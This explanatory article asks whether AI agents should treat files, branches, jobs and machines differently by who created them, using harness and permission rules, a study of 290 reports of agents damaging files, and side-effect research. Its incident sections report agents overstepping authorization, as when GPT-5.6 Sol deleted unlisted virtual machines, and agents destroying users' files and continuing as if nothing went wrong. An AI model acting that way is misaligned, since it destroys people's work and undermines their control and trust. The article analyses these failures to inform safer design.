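# Should AI agents treat objects differently depending on who created them?

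## What does it mean to treat an object by its creator?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command shell or a file editor, over many steps. People use agents to write and test software, administer servers, analyse data and organise documents, and this work involves editing and deleting things. The agent made some of these things itself. Others are the work of the person who gave the task, the company that set the agent up, a colleague or another agent. Should the agent treat them differently for that reason? Computer security has decades-old rules about who may access whose files, but they mostly assume that a program deletes a file because the person at the keyboard told it to. An agent chooses many of its actions itself, based on a request that may be only a few words long.

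An object is anything an agent can change, such as a file, a line of code, a branch of a software project, a database record, a virtual machine, or a job running on a cluster.

### How an agent comes to change things

A language model only produces text. The harness is the program that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and applies permission checks. United Nations University's July 2026 report, *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines it similarly and adds that the harness also gives the model its context and keeps its state. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "agent" to mean the model together with everything around it that lets it act. The distinction between model and harness still matters because the harness can block an action the model proposes.

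*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) describes the cycle. Someone starts a session in a project directory and types a request. The harness sends the request to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness may prompt for approval before running the call. It then sends the result back to the model, which issues the next call. A session can include hundreds of these rounds.

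An agent can access files in two ways. It can use built-in tools to read, write and search files, and because the harness implements these tools, it can check the path in each call. The agent can also use the shell to run any program, but then the harness can inspect only the command string, which may not show what the command will do to the disk. In both cases, as Zhong and colleagues note, the agent operates with the user's privileges. The operating system therefore treats a deletion by the agent the same as one by the user, and ordinary file permissions do not separate the two because they attach to accounts.

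The user is the person whose task the agent is doing. The operator is the company or administrator that deploys and configures the agent. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, defines both by role, so a developer who builds an application and then uses it is both operator and user. When an agent hands parts of its task to subagents, it is their operator, their user, or both. Other people and agents can take part in a conversation without holding either role, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider their interests without being bound by their instructions. A colleague whose work is in the user's project is even further removed, since the agent's actions can affect them even if they never appear in the conversation.

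### A folder to clean up

Suppose an agent is working for a developer in a project folder under git, the usual program for keeping versions of code. Git saves a snapshot whenever someone commits their changes. It also lets people work on parallel lines of development, called branches, and push them to a shared server. The project contains:

- `billing.py`, which the user edited this morning and has not committed, so that the only copy of the edits is the one on disk;
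- `deploy.yaml`, a configuration file that the operator wrote;
- three temporary files that the agent created an hour ago while running tests;
- `fix-login`, a branch that a colleague pushed to the shared server and that the user's machine has since fetched;
- `old_export.csv`, a file of unknown origin.

The user types "clean this up".

The simplest creator-based rule lets an agent delete what it made but requires it to ask before deleting anything else. The simplest location-based rule instead lets the agent delete anything in a particular folder and nothing outside it.

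| Object | Rule by creator | Rule by location |
|---|---|---|
| The user's uncommitted edits | Ask first | May delete |
| The operator's configuration file | Ask first | May delete |
| The agent's temporary files | May delete | May delete |
| The colleague's branch | Ask first | May delete the local copy, not the branch on the server |
| The file of unknown origin | No answer until someone sets a default | May delete |

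The rules agree fully only on the temporary files, and each leaves one case unclear. The creator-based rule doesn't settle how to treat `old_export.csv`. A cautious designer would have the agent treat an unknown file as somebody else's, while a permissive one would have it treat the file as nobody's. The location-based rule is unclear about the branch. A copy of `fix-login` sits in a hidden directory inside the folder, but the branch the colleague relies on is on the server, and a single command typed inside the folder can delete it there. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering post about its coding agent, gives an example of this confusion in practice. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only the local ones, but the agent targeted those on the server.

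"What the agent made" needs a boundary too. If the user closed the session after the tests and opened a new one, are the hour-old temporary files still the agent's? In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. By default, it blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. This rule uses a file's age, which is only a rough guide to who created it. The rule would protect the temporary files if they came from an earlier session, even though the same agent wrote them. It would not cover `old_export.csv` if another program had put it in the folder during the current session, even though the agent had no part in creating it.

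Working systems already combine these ideas. Zhong and colleagues compared the policies that six harnesses apply to their built-in file tools and found that five use location-based rules, with different defaults inside and outside the project directory. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) quoted the default rules that auto mode launched with in March. They let the agent delete local files in its working directory, but not carry out "irreversible destruction of pre-existing files", so the permission depends on both a file's location and its age.

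### Creator, owner, location, authorization

A developer who says "my branch" may mean that she wrote it, that she decides what happens to it, or only that it is on her laptop. If the question is whether to delete it, she may also mean that she has agreed to the deletion. Everyday speech doesn't distinguish these meanings, and neither do many informal rules for agents.

An object's provenance is the record of who or what created it and who has changed it since. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), a guide to the web standard for such records, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. An agent has only this record to go on, so it can't tell who created a file like `old_export.csv`, which has no provenance.

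An object's owner is the party with the right to decide what happens to it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary of security terms, describes an *information owner* as an official who has authority over specified information and is responsible for the controls on it, from its generation to its disposal. The definition does not require the owner to have produced the information.

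Authorization is permission for a particular action on a particular object, given by someone entitled to give it. NIST's *authorization* gathers a dozen or so definitions from different standards. Some define it as a right that a user or program holds. The one closest to the sense needed for agents defines it as a check that a requested action is approved for a specific entity. Designers choose how specific the permission must be, and Anthropic chose a strict standard for auto mode. It explains in its configuration guide that a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, which overwrites the shared history with the local version, but a request to "force-push this branch" does.

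Location needs no definition, only the reminder that it includes servers as well as folders. Any two of these four facts can come apart.

When someone makes a thing on another's behalf, the creator and the owner are different. University of Toronto's *NIST Definitions* reproduces a definition under which US federal information belongs to the nation as a whole, whoever originated, created or compiled it. Likewise, the agent made the temporary files in the folder for the user's task and on the user's machine, so the user decides whether they stay.

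An object's creator is separate from its location. Suppose the agent had written its temporary files to `/tmp`, a scratch directory that all the programs on a machine share. The agent would still have created those files, but they would be outside the project and next to files it didn't create. Anthropic's default rules for auto mode block any deletion in a shared scratch directory that picks its targets by pattern or age instead of naming a specific path.

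An agent may also lack authorization to change its own work. Git lets a developer amend the latest commit, which replaces it with a corrected one. In auto mode, the classifier blocks an agent from amending its own commit after pushing it, unless the agent is only rewording the message. Other people may have built on the pushed version by then. The classifier also blocks amendments to commits made before the session, which on its own would look like a rule about creators.

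On a shared machine, an object's location doesn't show who owns it. A computing cluster may hold fifty researchers' jobs in one queue. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, an agent was told "cancel my job". It searched the cluster for the nearest matching name and tried to delete that job, which could have been another person's.

Ownership and authorization are easy to confuse in the folder, because the owner is also the one giving the orders. The user owns the edits to `billing.py` and said "clean this up", but that does not mean the user agreed to lose the morning's work. Anthropic designed auto mode to interpret such requests narrowly. Its classifier blocks commands such as `git reset --hard` by default, on the assumption that they would discard uncommitted changes. Before such a command, Claude Code checks for uncommitted work and passes the result to the classifier.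 According to Anthropic, an approval lifts the block only if it names both the action and the specific thing that makes the action dangerous.

That leaves location and authorization. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test scenario much like the folder above. A user casually asks an agent to tidy a directory that holds two pieces of trash, two project files and a backup with the only copy of the production credentials. Deleting the backup is out of bounds, even though it lies in that directory, because the prompt doesn't authorize it. The paper defines an action as "overeager" if the prompt doesn't explicitly or implicitly authorize it and it either changes something in the environment or reads from a list of sensitive places fixed in advance. This definition doesn't mention the creator, but it leaves open whether authorship could help determine what a vague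 prompt implicitly authorizes.

### Three possible answers

The disagreement about creators is easiest to see with a fourth file. It sits beside the agent's three temporary files and has the same kind of name and contents, but the user made it by hand.

One answer is that the creator never matters. On this view, the agent should consider only whether the user authorized the deletion, what the file contains and whether anyone could recover it. If those are the same for all four files, the agent should treat them alike. If the fourth file deserves protection, it is because someone needs it, and the agent's own three files would deserve the same protection if someone needed them.

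On a second view, the creator matters as evidence. Nobody told the agent which files are disposable, so it has to infer this partly from who made them. From its own commands, the agent can tell why its three files exist and that the tests are over. It has no comparable evidence about the fourth, so it has reason to look inside the file or ask. Other evidence can outweigh authorship, so once the user says "that one can go too", it no longer matters who made the file.

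The third answer is that who created an object should determine the agent's permissions. The harness, or another system outside the model, tracks what the agent has made and blocks it from deleting anything else. It blocks deletion of the fourth file, however good the model's reasons are, until someone entitled to grant permission does so. Such a rule can be absolute, or it can be a default that explicit consent overrides. Auto mode has a rule of the second kind. Anthropic's list of blocked actions includes deleting a stateful resource, such as a database, that Claude did not create in the session and the user did not name, unless a more specific deletion rule applies. The list of permitted actions includes deleting the exact jobs that Claude created earlier in the same session. The creator does not quite determine permissions under these rules, though, because the classifier that applies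 them is itself a language model working from rules written in prose, and it can misjudge who made what.

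## What happens when agents disregard who made what?

Agents have deleted home directories, family photographs and project code that other people made. These failures are the practical reason for asking whether creators matter, and the kind of rule that would help depends on how they happened. Some agents deleted files without checking whose they were. Others tried to delete their own scratch files but got the path wrong, and a reminder to respect other people's work would not have prevented that.

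### The 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues assembled the largest collection of such failures, with 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 are issues filed on GitHub, where software projects keep their code and track bugs. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (61). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

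The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They first read 100 themselves and worked out definitions. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest and revised the definitions as they went.

The figures on impact come from the 207 incidents and attacks, and each percentage leaves out the reports that lack the relevant information.

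| What the researchers recorded | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| **Operation** | |
| Writing over files | 44% |
| Deleting files | 39% |
| Leaking secrets | 17% |
| **Harm outside the project directory** | 42% |
| System files | 15% |
| The user's other files | 14% |
| Secrets | 13% |
| **Recovery** | |
| Impossible, everything lost | 23% |
| Impossible, part of the data lost | 17% |
| Possible with substantial effort | 29% |
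| Easy | 31% |

So 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. Partial losses typically involved work not yet committed to git, like the morning's edits to `billing.py` in the example folder. The agents were poor at noticing damage. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, which is a bad sign for any rule that relies on the agent to catch its own mistakes.

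Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes across all 290 reports, and a report could have several. They found a model error in 168. In 76 of these the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user wanted archived or renamed. In 50 it pursued the right goal but did more than the user had asked.

One of the wrong-scope reports comes close to a direct test of a creator-based rule. A user asked an agent to delete only the files that the agent had created, and it deleted all the project code. The researchers' one-line summary doesn't explain why. The agent may have had no reliable list of its own files, or it may have had one and ignored it. Both are plausible, because the study found 38 reports in which an agent ignored an instruction and 28 in which the instruction dropped out of its context, the text a model can take into account at one time. Instructions can drop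 out when a harness condenses a long session to save space, and an agent's record of which files it made could be lost in the same way.

These numbers don't give the chance that an agent will damage somebody's files, because the study counts reports and there is no matching count of the sessions that went well. Coding agents have millions of users, so 158 confirmed incidents in two years could be a very small share, but many people who lose a file never write about it. Those who lose a whole drive are probably more likely to post than those who lose a scratch file, so the 40% for permanent loss may well be too high for agent accidents in general. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about GitHub's Copilot also don't show which product is safer, since the two differ in how many people use them, what they use them for, and where they complain.

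Zhong and colleagues also didn't label who had made the damaged files, only where they were, so finding out whether authorship would have made a difference means going through individual cases. Their remedy, a file system called YoloFS, holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and works without information about who made the files.

### Guessing whose it is

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of models with Sol as its flagship. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, describes an incident from the company's internal use. A user had authorized Sol to delete three remote virtual machines by name. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked. Without asking, it chose three other machines, killed active processes and force-removed worktrees, the folders where git puts a branch's files for someone to work on. It later acknowledged that this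 might have destroyed uncommitted work on one of the machines, and it stopped after the user objected.

It is hard to call this a slip, because the agent had the list of names and chose machines that were not on it. OpenAI attributes this type of misbehaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating every action as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. When the company simulated internal coding sessions, Sol took seriously objectionable actions more often than its predecessor GPT-5.5, though OpenAI says the absolute rates remain low. These are actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval.

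The agents in Anthropic's "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job" examples both guessed at their targets, one with a pattern match and the other by the similarity of a name. "My" refers to ownership, and a similar name is weak evidence of ownership. Two researchers running the same experiment may well give their jobs nearly identical names. Cluster schedulers normally record which account submitted each job, so the agent could probably have found better evidence with a query.

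Anthropic distinguishes such overeager behaviour from honest mistakes, such as when an agent wrongly assumes a branch is its own. These mistakes are a problem for creator-based rules, because an agent can believe it is following the instruction "delete only what you made" and still delete a colleague's branch.

In other cases, the agent went beyond a permission that already had limits. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* tells of Nick Davidov, an investor who had Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, tidy his wife's desktop in early 2026. Davidov gave it permission to delete temporary Office files only. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, somewhere between 15,000 and 27,000 files. (Docker sells software for isolating programs from one another, so it has an interest in such stories.)

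The news report *Directory Change Triggered Failure* quotes a post by the developer Bruno Lemos: "GPT-5.6 Sol just deleted my entire production database." According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), Sol had decided by itself to run "destructive integration tests". Such tests often empty a database to start from a known state, which is harmless on a copy. Neither account makes clear whether the agent had mistaken the live database for a test copy.

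### Getting the path wrong

The most widely reported deletions of 2026 had little to do with guesses about ownership. On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex at OpenAI, gave the company's explanation for "a handful" of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Most happened when Codex had full access to the machine, with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model would try to point `$HOME`, the setting that normally holds the location of the user's home directory, to a temporary folder. It would then delete `$HOME` by mistake, and with it the user's real files. This can happen if the model changes the setting in one shell and runs the deletion in another, where `$HOME` still has its old value.

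Matt Shumer, the head of the AI company OthersideAI, lost most of his Mac home directory this way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes a cleanup task in which Codex started a second agent to review the work. The reviewing agent filled in the wrong value for `$HOME` and ran `rm -rf` on Shumer's directory. That command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, and most of the files were gone before Shumer stopped it.

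OpenAI told users that the file deletions were extremely rare but should not happen even with full access, and it promised more safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Renascence's *OpenAI fixes Codex bug that deleted user files without consent* reports that OpenAI eventually fixed the problem by making Codex verify the target of a deletion command before running it.

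Claude Code had produced the same result in November 2025 while trying to remove a directory named `~` that it had created by accident. It ran `rm -rf ~` without quotation marks around the tilde, so the shell replaced the tilde with the path to the user's home directory. Docker takes the case from a GitHub issue, and Zhong and colleagues list a deletion with the same cause. The agent was right that it had made the directory, and a creator-based rule allows an agent to clean up after itself. Less than two weeks later, Willison (2025) quoted a post-mortem that Claude wrote for another user, who had lost most of the files on a Mac. The command that deleted them listed three project folders followed by `~/`.

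An agent can also be wrong about what it has made. In August 2026 a developer asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup. The agent was working on Windows in a Unix-style shell, which writes `C:\Users\` as `/c/Users/`. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the unfamiliar path for a backup it had put in the wrong place. It deleted the developer's whole profile folder to undo its supposed error, and afterwards apologized for a "typo".

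Later that month, the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 GB of data while building something very like a creator-based rule. Guillemot's agents kept leaving junk in `/tmp`, so Guillemot asked Claude for a script that would give each agent its own folder there and empty it when the agent finished. Claude started a second copy of itself to check that the script was safe. The harness flagged the script as risky and moved the session to older models, ending with Claude Opus 4.8, which ran the safety test and wiped Guillemot's home directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a collision between variables in the test.

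In September, Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to the developer's since-deleted Reddit post, which TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported. The agent was repairing software for analysing stock-options data, and most of the work had gone well before it had to rebuild a test environment. That environment contained junctions, which look like subfolders in Windows but point to folders elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent treated the junctions as real folders, so the deletion passed through them into the developer's working files. It also wrecked the project's git data, so the file history was lost too. The agent had written the faulty cleanup script itself, according to the French news report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé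 en seulement 103 secondes*.

Several other reports also involve Windows. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a Codex command that was meant to delete a small temporary folder but apparently emptied the entire workspace. The command had passed through two shells, and the user suspects that the folder's name was lost between them, leaving the current folder as the target. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a case from 4 August in which a user asked Codex to audit the files from its earlier sessions. One file contained a copy of Codex's own safety instructions, and the shell ran part of that text as a command. This deleted the user's home directory, although neither the user nor Codex had decided to delete anything.

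Some of these accounts have stronger evidence than others. OpenAI confirmed the `$HOME` deletions after an investigation, and the virtual machine case and Anthropic's examples come from the companies' own monitoring. Nearly all the others are individual users' stories, sometimes retold by a news site, and users can misread what happened on their machines. New reports have continued to appear since Zhong and colleagues' study ended. In one, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd*, lasertiger says a botched reboot cost more than $10,000.

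### Would a rule about creators have helped?

Under the simplest creator-based rule, an agent deletes what it made and asks about the rest. The model might merely be given this rule, or the system around the model might enforce it using a record of what the agent has created. The table gives a judgement for each case, assuming the record is accurate and nobody approves the deletion by mistake.

| Case | If the model only knew the rule | If the system enforced it |
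|---|---|---|
| Old branches on the server | Probably prevented | Prevented |
| Somebody's job on the cluster | Probably prevented | Prevented |
| Three substitute virtual machines | Possibly prevented | Prevented, unless the agent had created them |
| Production database | Unclear | Prevented |
| All the project code | Not prevented | Prevented |
| Family photographs | Not prevented | Prevented |
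| Home directory, through `$HOME` or `~` | Not prevented | Prevented |
| Profile folder mistaken for a backup | Not prevented | Prevented |
| Home directory, during the cleanup script's safety test | Not prevented | Prevented |
| 48,000 files behind junctions | Not prevented | Prevented, if the system follows the links |
| Text from a session file run as a command | Not prevented | Prevented |
| Leaked passwords and keys | Not prevented | Not prevented |
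| Bad edits to a file the user wanted edited | Not prevented | Not prevented |

Knowing the rule helps most with the branches and the job. In both cases the agent had time to look at its targets, and nothing suggests it believed it had made them, so a reminder to ask about other people's things is appropriate. It is less clear that the rule helps with the virtual machines. If OpenAI is right that Sol tends to treat anything nobody has forbidden as allowed, an explicit prohibition might have stopped it. But Sol went outside the exact list the user had given it.

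In the project code and photograph cases, the agents had been given limits at least as clear as the rule and crossed them anyway. The agents in the home directory cases were mostly trying to delete things that the rule lets them delete. In the backup case, the rule would even have supported the deletion, because the agent falsely believed it had made the folder.

Enforcement would have stopped all of these, but only if the system had checked the actual files and not their names. Suppose a record lists `~` as something the agent created. A system that compares this record with the text of the command `rm -rf ~` finds a match and lets the command through. It has to check the real path after the shell expands the tilde. Similarly, if the system assumes that the agent owns everything inside a folder it made, a junction in that folder exposes whatever it points to.

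A sandbox that confines an agent to its project folder would also have protected the home directories, and it is simpler because it doesn't require records of who made what. Vaughan notes that none of the deletions reported in mid-July happened with Codex's sandbox on. Creator records add more protection when the agent has a legitimate reason to access what it destroys. The project code was inside the project, the photographs were on the desktop the agent was supposed to tidy, and Sol needed to be able to delete virtual machines to do its job.

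A rule about deletion would not prevent the harms in the last two rows of the table. An agent that leaks a password reads and sends it without deleting the file. Bad edits are a larger problem, since overwriting files is the most common operation in the study. A broader rule that also covers changes to other people's files would apply to some of these cases. But it would not stop an agent that is asked to fix a source file from replacing the code with placeholders, because the user has already given permission to change that file, whoever wrote it.

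Even an enforced rule works only while users leave it on. One Cursor user in Zhong and colleagues' collection turned off the delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 80 of the 290 reports, the harmful action went through because the user had set the harness to approve actions automatically. Requiring agents to ask before deleting somebody else's file would add to the prompts that lead people to turn on automatic approval.

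## Why would the creator matter?

An agent's questions take up people's time, so a rule that makes it ask about other people's files needs a better justification than a list of accidents. One argument is that the things people have made are evidence of what they want. Another is that an agent can usually remake its own output but not a person's. A third, based on rights, is that whoever makes a thing has a claim to it. Much of the thinking behind the first two arguments comes from research on simulated robots that predates coding agents.

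### What people leave in place

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that Alice asks to cross a room to a purple door. She forgets to mention the vase on the way, but the robot sees that it is intact. Alice has been walking around this room for some time, and a careless person would probably have broken the vase by now, so she has probably been avoiding it. The robot should therefore avoid it too.

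People often infer what others want from the state of a room. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of someone who walks into a room, sees an elaborate house of cards and starts to move more carefully. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats the state of a room as one of many kinds of human feedback, uses the example of a spotless carpet that people must have been walking around.

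Shah and colleagues turned the inference into an algorithm. They describe each state of the room by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and assume that Alice's preferences are a weighted sum of these features. The robot doesn't know the weights, which the paper calls θ. For any guess at θ, it can calculate how a person with those preferences would probably act, allowing for some mistakes, and therefore how likely each possible past is. It then adds up all the pasts that end in the room as the robot finds it, s₀:

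p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(past | θ) over all pasts that end in s₀

The algorithm searches for the weights that make this probability highest. If Alice didn't mind breaking vases, many of her likely routes would go through this one, so an intact vase is more probable if she gives broken vases a negative weight. The robot then adds the inferred preferences to its instructions and plans with the sum.

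In the project folder, s₀ is the state of the files when the session begins. Suppose the agent initially thinks the user is equally likely to want or not want the new lines in `billing.py`. The chance of finding such lines might be 90% if the user wants them, but only 5% if not, because few people spend a morning on code they don't want. The odds are then 18 to 1, or about 95%, that the user wants them. The agent can't infer the same about its own temporary files, because they were not in s₀ and its own commands fully explain why they exist.

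Authorship matters here because it shows whose choices an object reflects. Shah and colleagues had to give their robot a complete model of how the room changes, because without one it would be hard to tell which features people had created. A provenance record could supply some of that information directly. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) likewise separates what a user deliberately designed from what the user couldn't control, but its method learns a model of the past instead of starting with one. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the method learned to reproduce the balancing fairly well, though the researchers found it hard to train good enough models of the past.

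The inference can miss things people care about, or suggest they care about things they don't. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, the vase stood far from Alice's route but on the robot's. Alice had never had a chance to break it, so its survival was no evidence that she cared, and the robot walked into it. (When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered more routes and avoided the vase.) Similarly, a folder of photographs that nobody has opened for ten years may matter to someone, but its survival is little evidence of that. Other things survive only because nobody has had time to remove them, which may be true of `old_export.csv`. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Their model also assumes a single user, but the state of a shared server results from many people's choices.

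An agent can use this evidence more reliably to infer what to leave alone than to infer what to do. In another test, the robot found two apples in a basket and picked more without being told to. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is desirable. They also found that when the algorithm overestimated how long Alice had been active, it still inferred what to avoid but got worse at inferring what she wanted done. Similarly, a coding agent that finds somebody's half-finished edits in a file has good reason not to delete it, but little reason to finish the edits uninvited.

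The evidence that a user wants a document also doesn't depend on who wrote it. If the user asked the agent to write a report and has kept it for a week, both choices suggest that the user wants it.

### What the agent can make again

An agent that deletes its own test output can run the test again, because it usually still has the command. A person's draft depends on decisions and memories that the agent has never seen. To compare the two, multiply the chance that somebody still wants an object by what its permanent loss would cost, and then by the chance that nobody can recover it:

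expected loss = P(wanted) × value × P(unrecoverable)

The table gives value in minutes of work. The 40% for the draft is the share of losses in Zhong and colleagues' reports that were at least partly permanent. The other inputs are illustrative.

| Object | Chance someone wants it | Value (minutes) | Chance nobody can recover it | Expected loss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's temporary test file | 2% | 10 | 5% | 0.01 |
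| User's uncommitted draft | 90% | 180 | 40% | 65 |
| Program the user compiled from saved code | 50% | 10 | 2% | 0.1 |
| Agent's table of prices from a website that has since changed | 50% | 120 | 100% | 60 |

If a question takes half a minute of the user's time, the agent should ask about the draft whenever the chance that somebody wants it is above 0.7%. Asking about the temporary file is never worthwhile, because the expected loss would reach half a minute only if somebody certainly wanted it.

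If the 40% were only 10%, the draft's expected loss would still be 16 minutes. The formula also counts partial losses as total and leaves out difficult recoveries. If a partial loss destroys half the value and a difficult recovery takes an hour, the draft's expected loss is 67 minutes instead of 65, based on the shares in the same study.

The draft's expected loss is about 6,500 times that of the temporary file. Somebody is 45 times as likely to want the draft, losing it would do 18 times as much harm, and it is 8 times as likely that nobody can recover it. So most of the difference comes from what people want and how much work they have put in, and less comes from whether the file can be recovered.

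The last two rows break the pattern. Anyone with the code can rebuild the program the user compiled in minutes, but the agent can't collect the prices in its table a second time. Even if the source data is still available, an agent may be unable to reproduce its work. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a second attempt will differ from the first, and the harness may have dropped the details of how the agent did the work when condensing its history. This matters for a report that other people have quoted, though hardly for a test file.

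Still, agents leave a lot of clutter. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents exceed their tasks, found unrequested test and draft scripts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. An agent that had to ask about each of these would repeatedly take half a minute of the user's time over files worth almost nothing.

### A claim from labour

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people own their labour. By mixing it with something unowned, a person makes that thing their property, provided they leave enough, and as good, for others. If the argument extends to files, deleting a colleague's branch wrongs the colleague even when nobody wants the branch and a backup exists. The expected loss is close to zero in that case, so it can't explain the wrong.

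The standard objection is that people don't necessarily come to own a thing by mixing their labour with it. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has merely wasted the juice. Software raises a further problem, because almost everything in a project already has an owner. A developer usually works on an employer's code under a contract that settles who owns the result. The definition of US federal information mentioned earlier disregards the creator.

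Locke's theory helps even less with the agent's own files. Locke counted "the turfs my servant has cut" as the master's property. If an agent's work is like the servant's, it belongs to the user or the operator, and making a file gives the agent no right to delete it. The theory gives a reason to leave people's work alone, but permission to delete temporary files has to come from their owner. An agent can reasonably presume it has that permission, because these files exist only to help with the task.

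The remaining part of the argument is the owner's right to decide. That right is a reason for an agent to ask before deleting a colleague's branch, even when deleting it would do little harm. Because the right belongs to the owner, the creator matters mainly as a clue to who the owner is.

### Measuring a side effect

Research on side effects offers a more general approach. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a number called the reward and is indifferent to anything the reward leaves out. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, mention an agent whose task is to eliminate a computer virus and which should not delete files unnecessarily. Instead of listing everything such an agent must spare, they subtract a penalty:

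total reward = task reward − β × distance between the actual state and a baseline state

The weight β sets how much side effects count. Unlike a ban, a penalty allows necessary damage. An agent making an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. It will also walk around a vase if the detour reduces its reward only slightly.

The agent's starting state is an obvious baseline, but the penalty then also counts changes that other people make. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents with this baseline and two of the three distance measures took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. In a shared folder, such an agent might undo a colleague's edits to keep the folder as it was.

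Other baselines describe what would have happened without the agent's actions. One is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced another, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. In effect, its baseline is that the agent does nothing from now on.

The table shows how deleting a file changes the distance from each baseline. Distance here is a crude measure, the number of files that exist in one state but not the other. The agent made the temporary file during today's session and delivered the report last week. The "never acted" baseline has two columns because it depends on the chosen starting point.

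| File deleted | Never acted since its first session | Never acted since today's session began | Does nothing from now on | Simplest creator-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's temporary file | −1 | −1 | +1 | May delete |
| User's file | +1 | +1 | +1 | Ask first |
| Last week's report | −1 | +1 | +1 | May delete |

If the "never acted" baseline goes back to the first session, the signs match the creator-based rule, but the penalty also rewards the agent for deleting its own work, because each deletion brings the world closer to one in which it never acted. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. In their test, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. With several versions of the never-acted baseline, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An agent with the same incentive could deliver a report and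 then delete it.

This baseline also depends on whether the agent caused something to exist, not on who created it. Suppose the user has written two pages of notes on the agent's report. Without the agent, neither the report nor the notes would exist, so deleting the notes also reduces the distance from the baseline. A creator-based rule would protect the notes because the user wrote them.

Counting from today's session protects both the report and the notes. This resembles auto mode's rule about files that existed before the session, and it has the same weakness with yesterday's temporary files.

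If the baseline is that the agent does nothing from now on, all three files would survive, so the crude distance penalises every deletion equally. Krakovna and colleagues propose a better measure, relative reachability, which is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

distance = the average over all states of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability from the actual state, 0)

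Deleting the temporary file now counts as a small loss, because the agent can make it again. Deleting the user's draft counts as a much larger one, because the agent may have no way to bring it back. Deleting the report falls in between, because the agent could write another but probably not the same one. This ordering depends on what the agent can restore, not on who made the file, so the measure would also protect the agent's table of prices.

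Turner and colleagues measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. In their small test worlds, five randomly chosen goals were enough to discourage side effects, although nobody had told the agent which side effects mattered. They also note that each baseline depends on an assumption about how the world came to suit people. For the never-acted baseline, the assumption is that processes already under way at the start would produce a good state. For the baseline of doing nothing from now on, it is that people keep adjusting to what the agent does. The second assumption suits last week's report better, because colleagues may have linked to it or made decisions based on it, whereas nobody has made plans around the temporary file.

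Shah and colleagues object that all such penalties also count changes that people want. In one of their tests, a toy train needed new batteries. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences saw that one battery was gone and the train was running, so it supplied the next. Agents with side-effect penalties let the train stop when their instructions didn't mention it, because they treated using up a battery as damage. A penalty can likewise keep an agent from deleting a draft that the user wants gone, unless the task reward reflects that wish.

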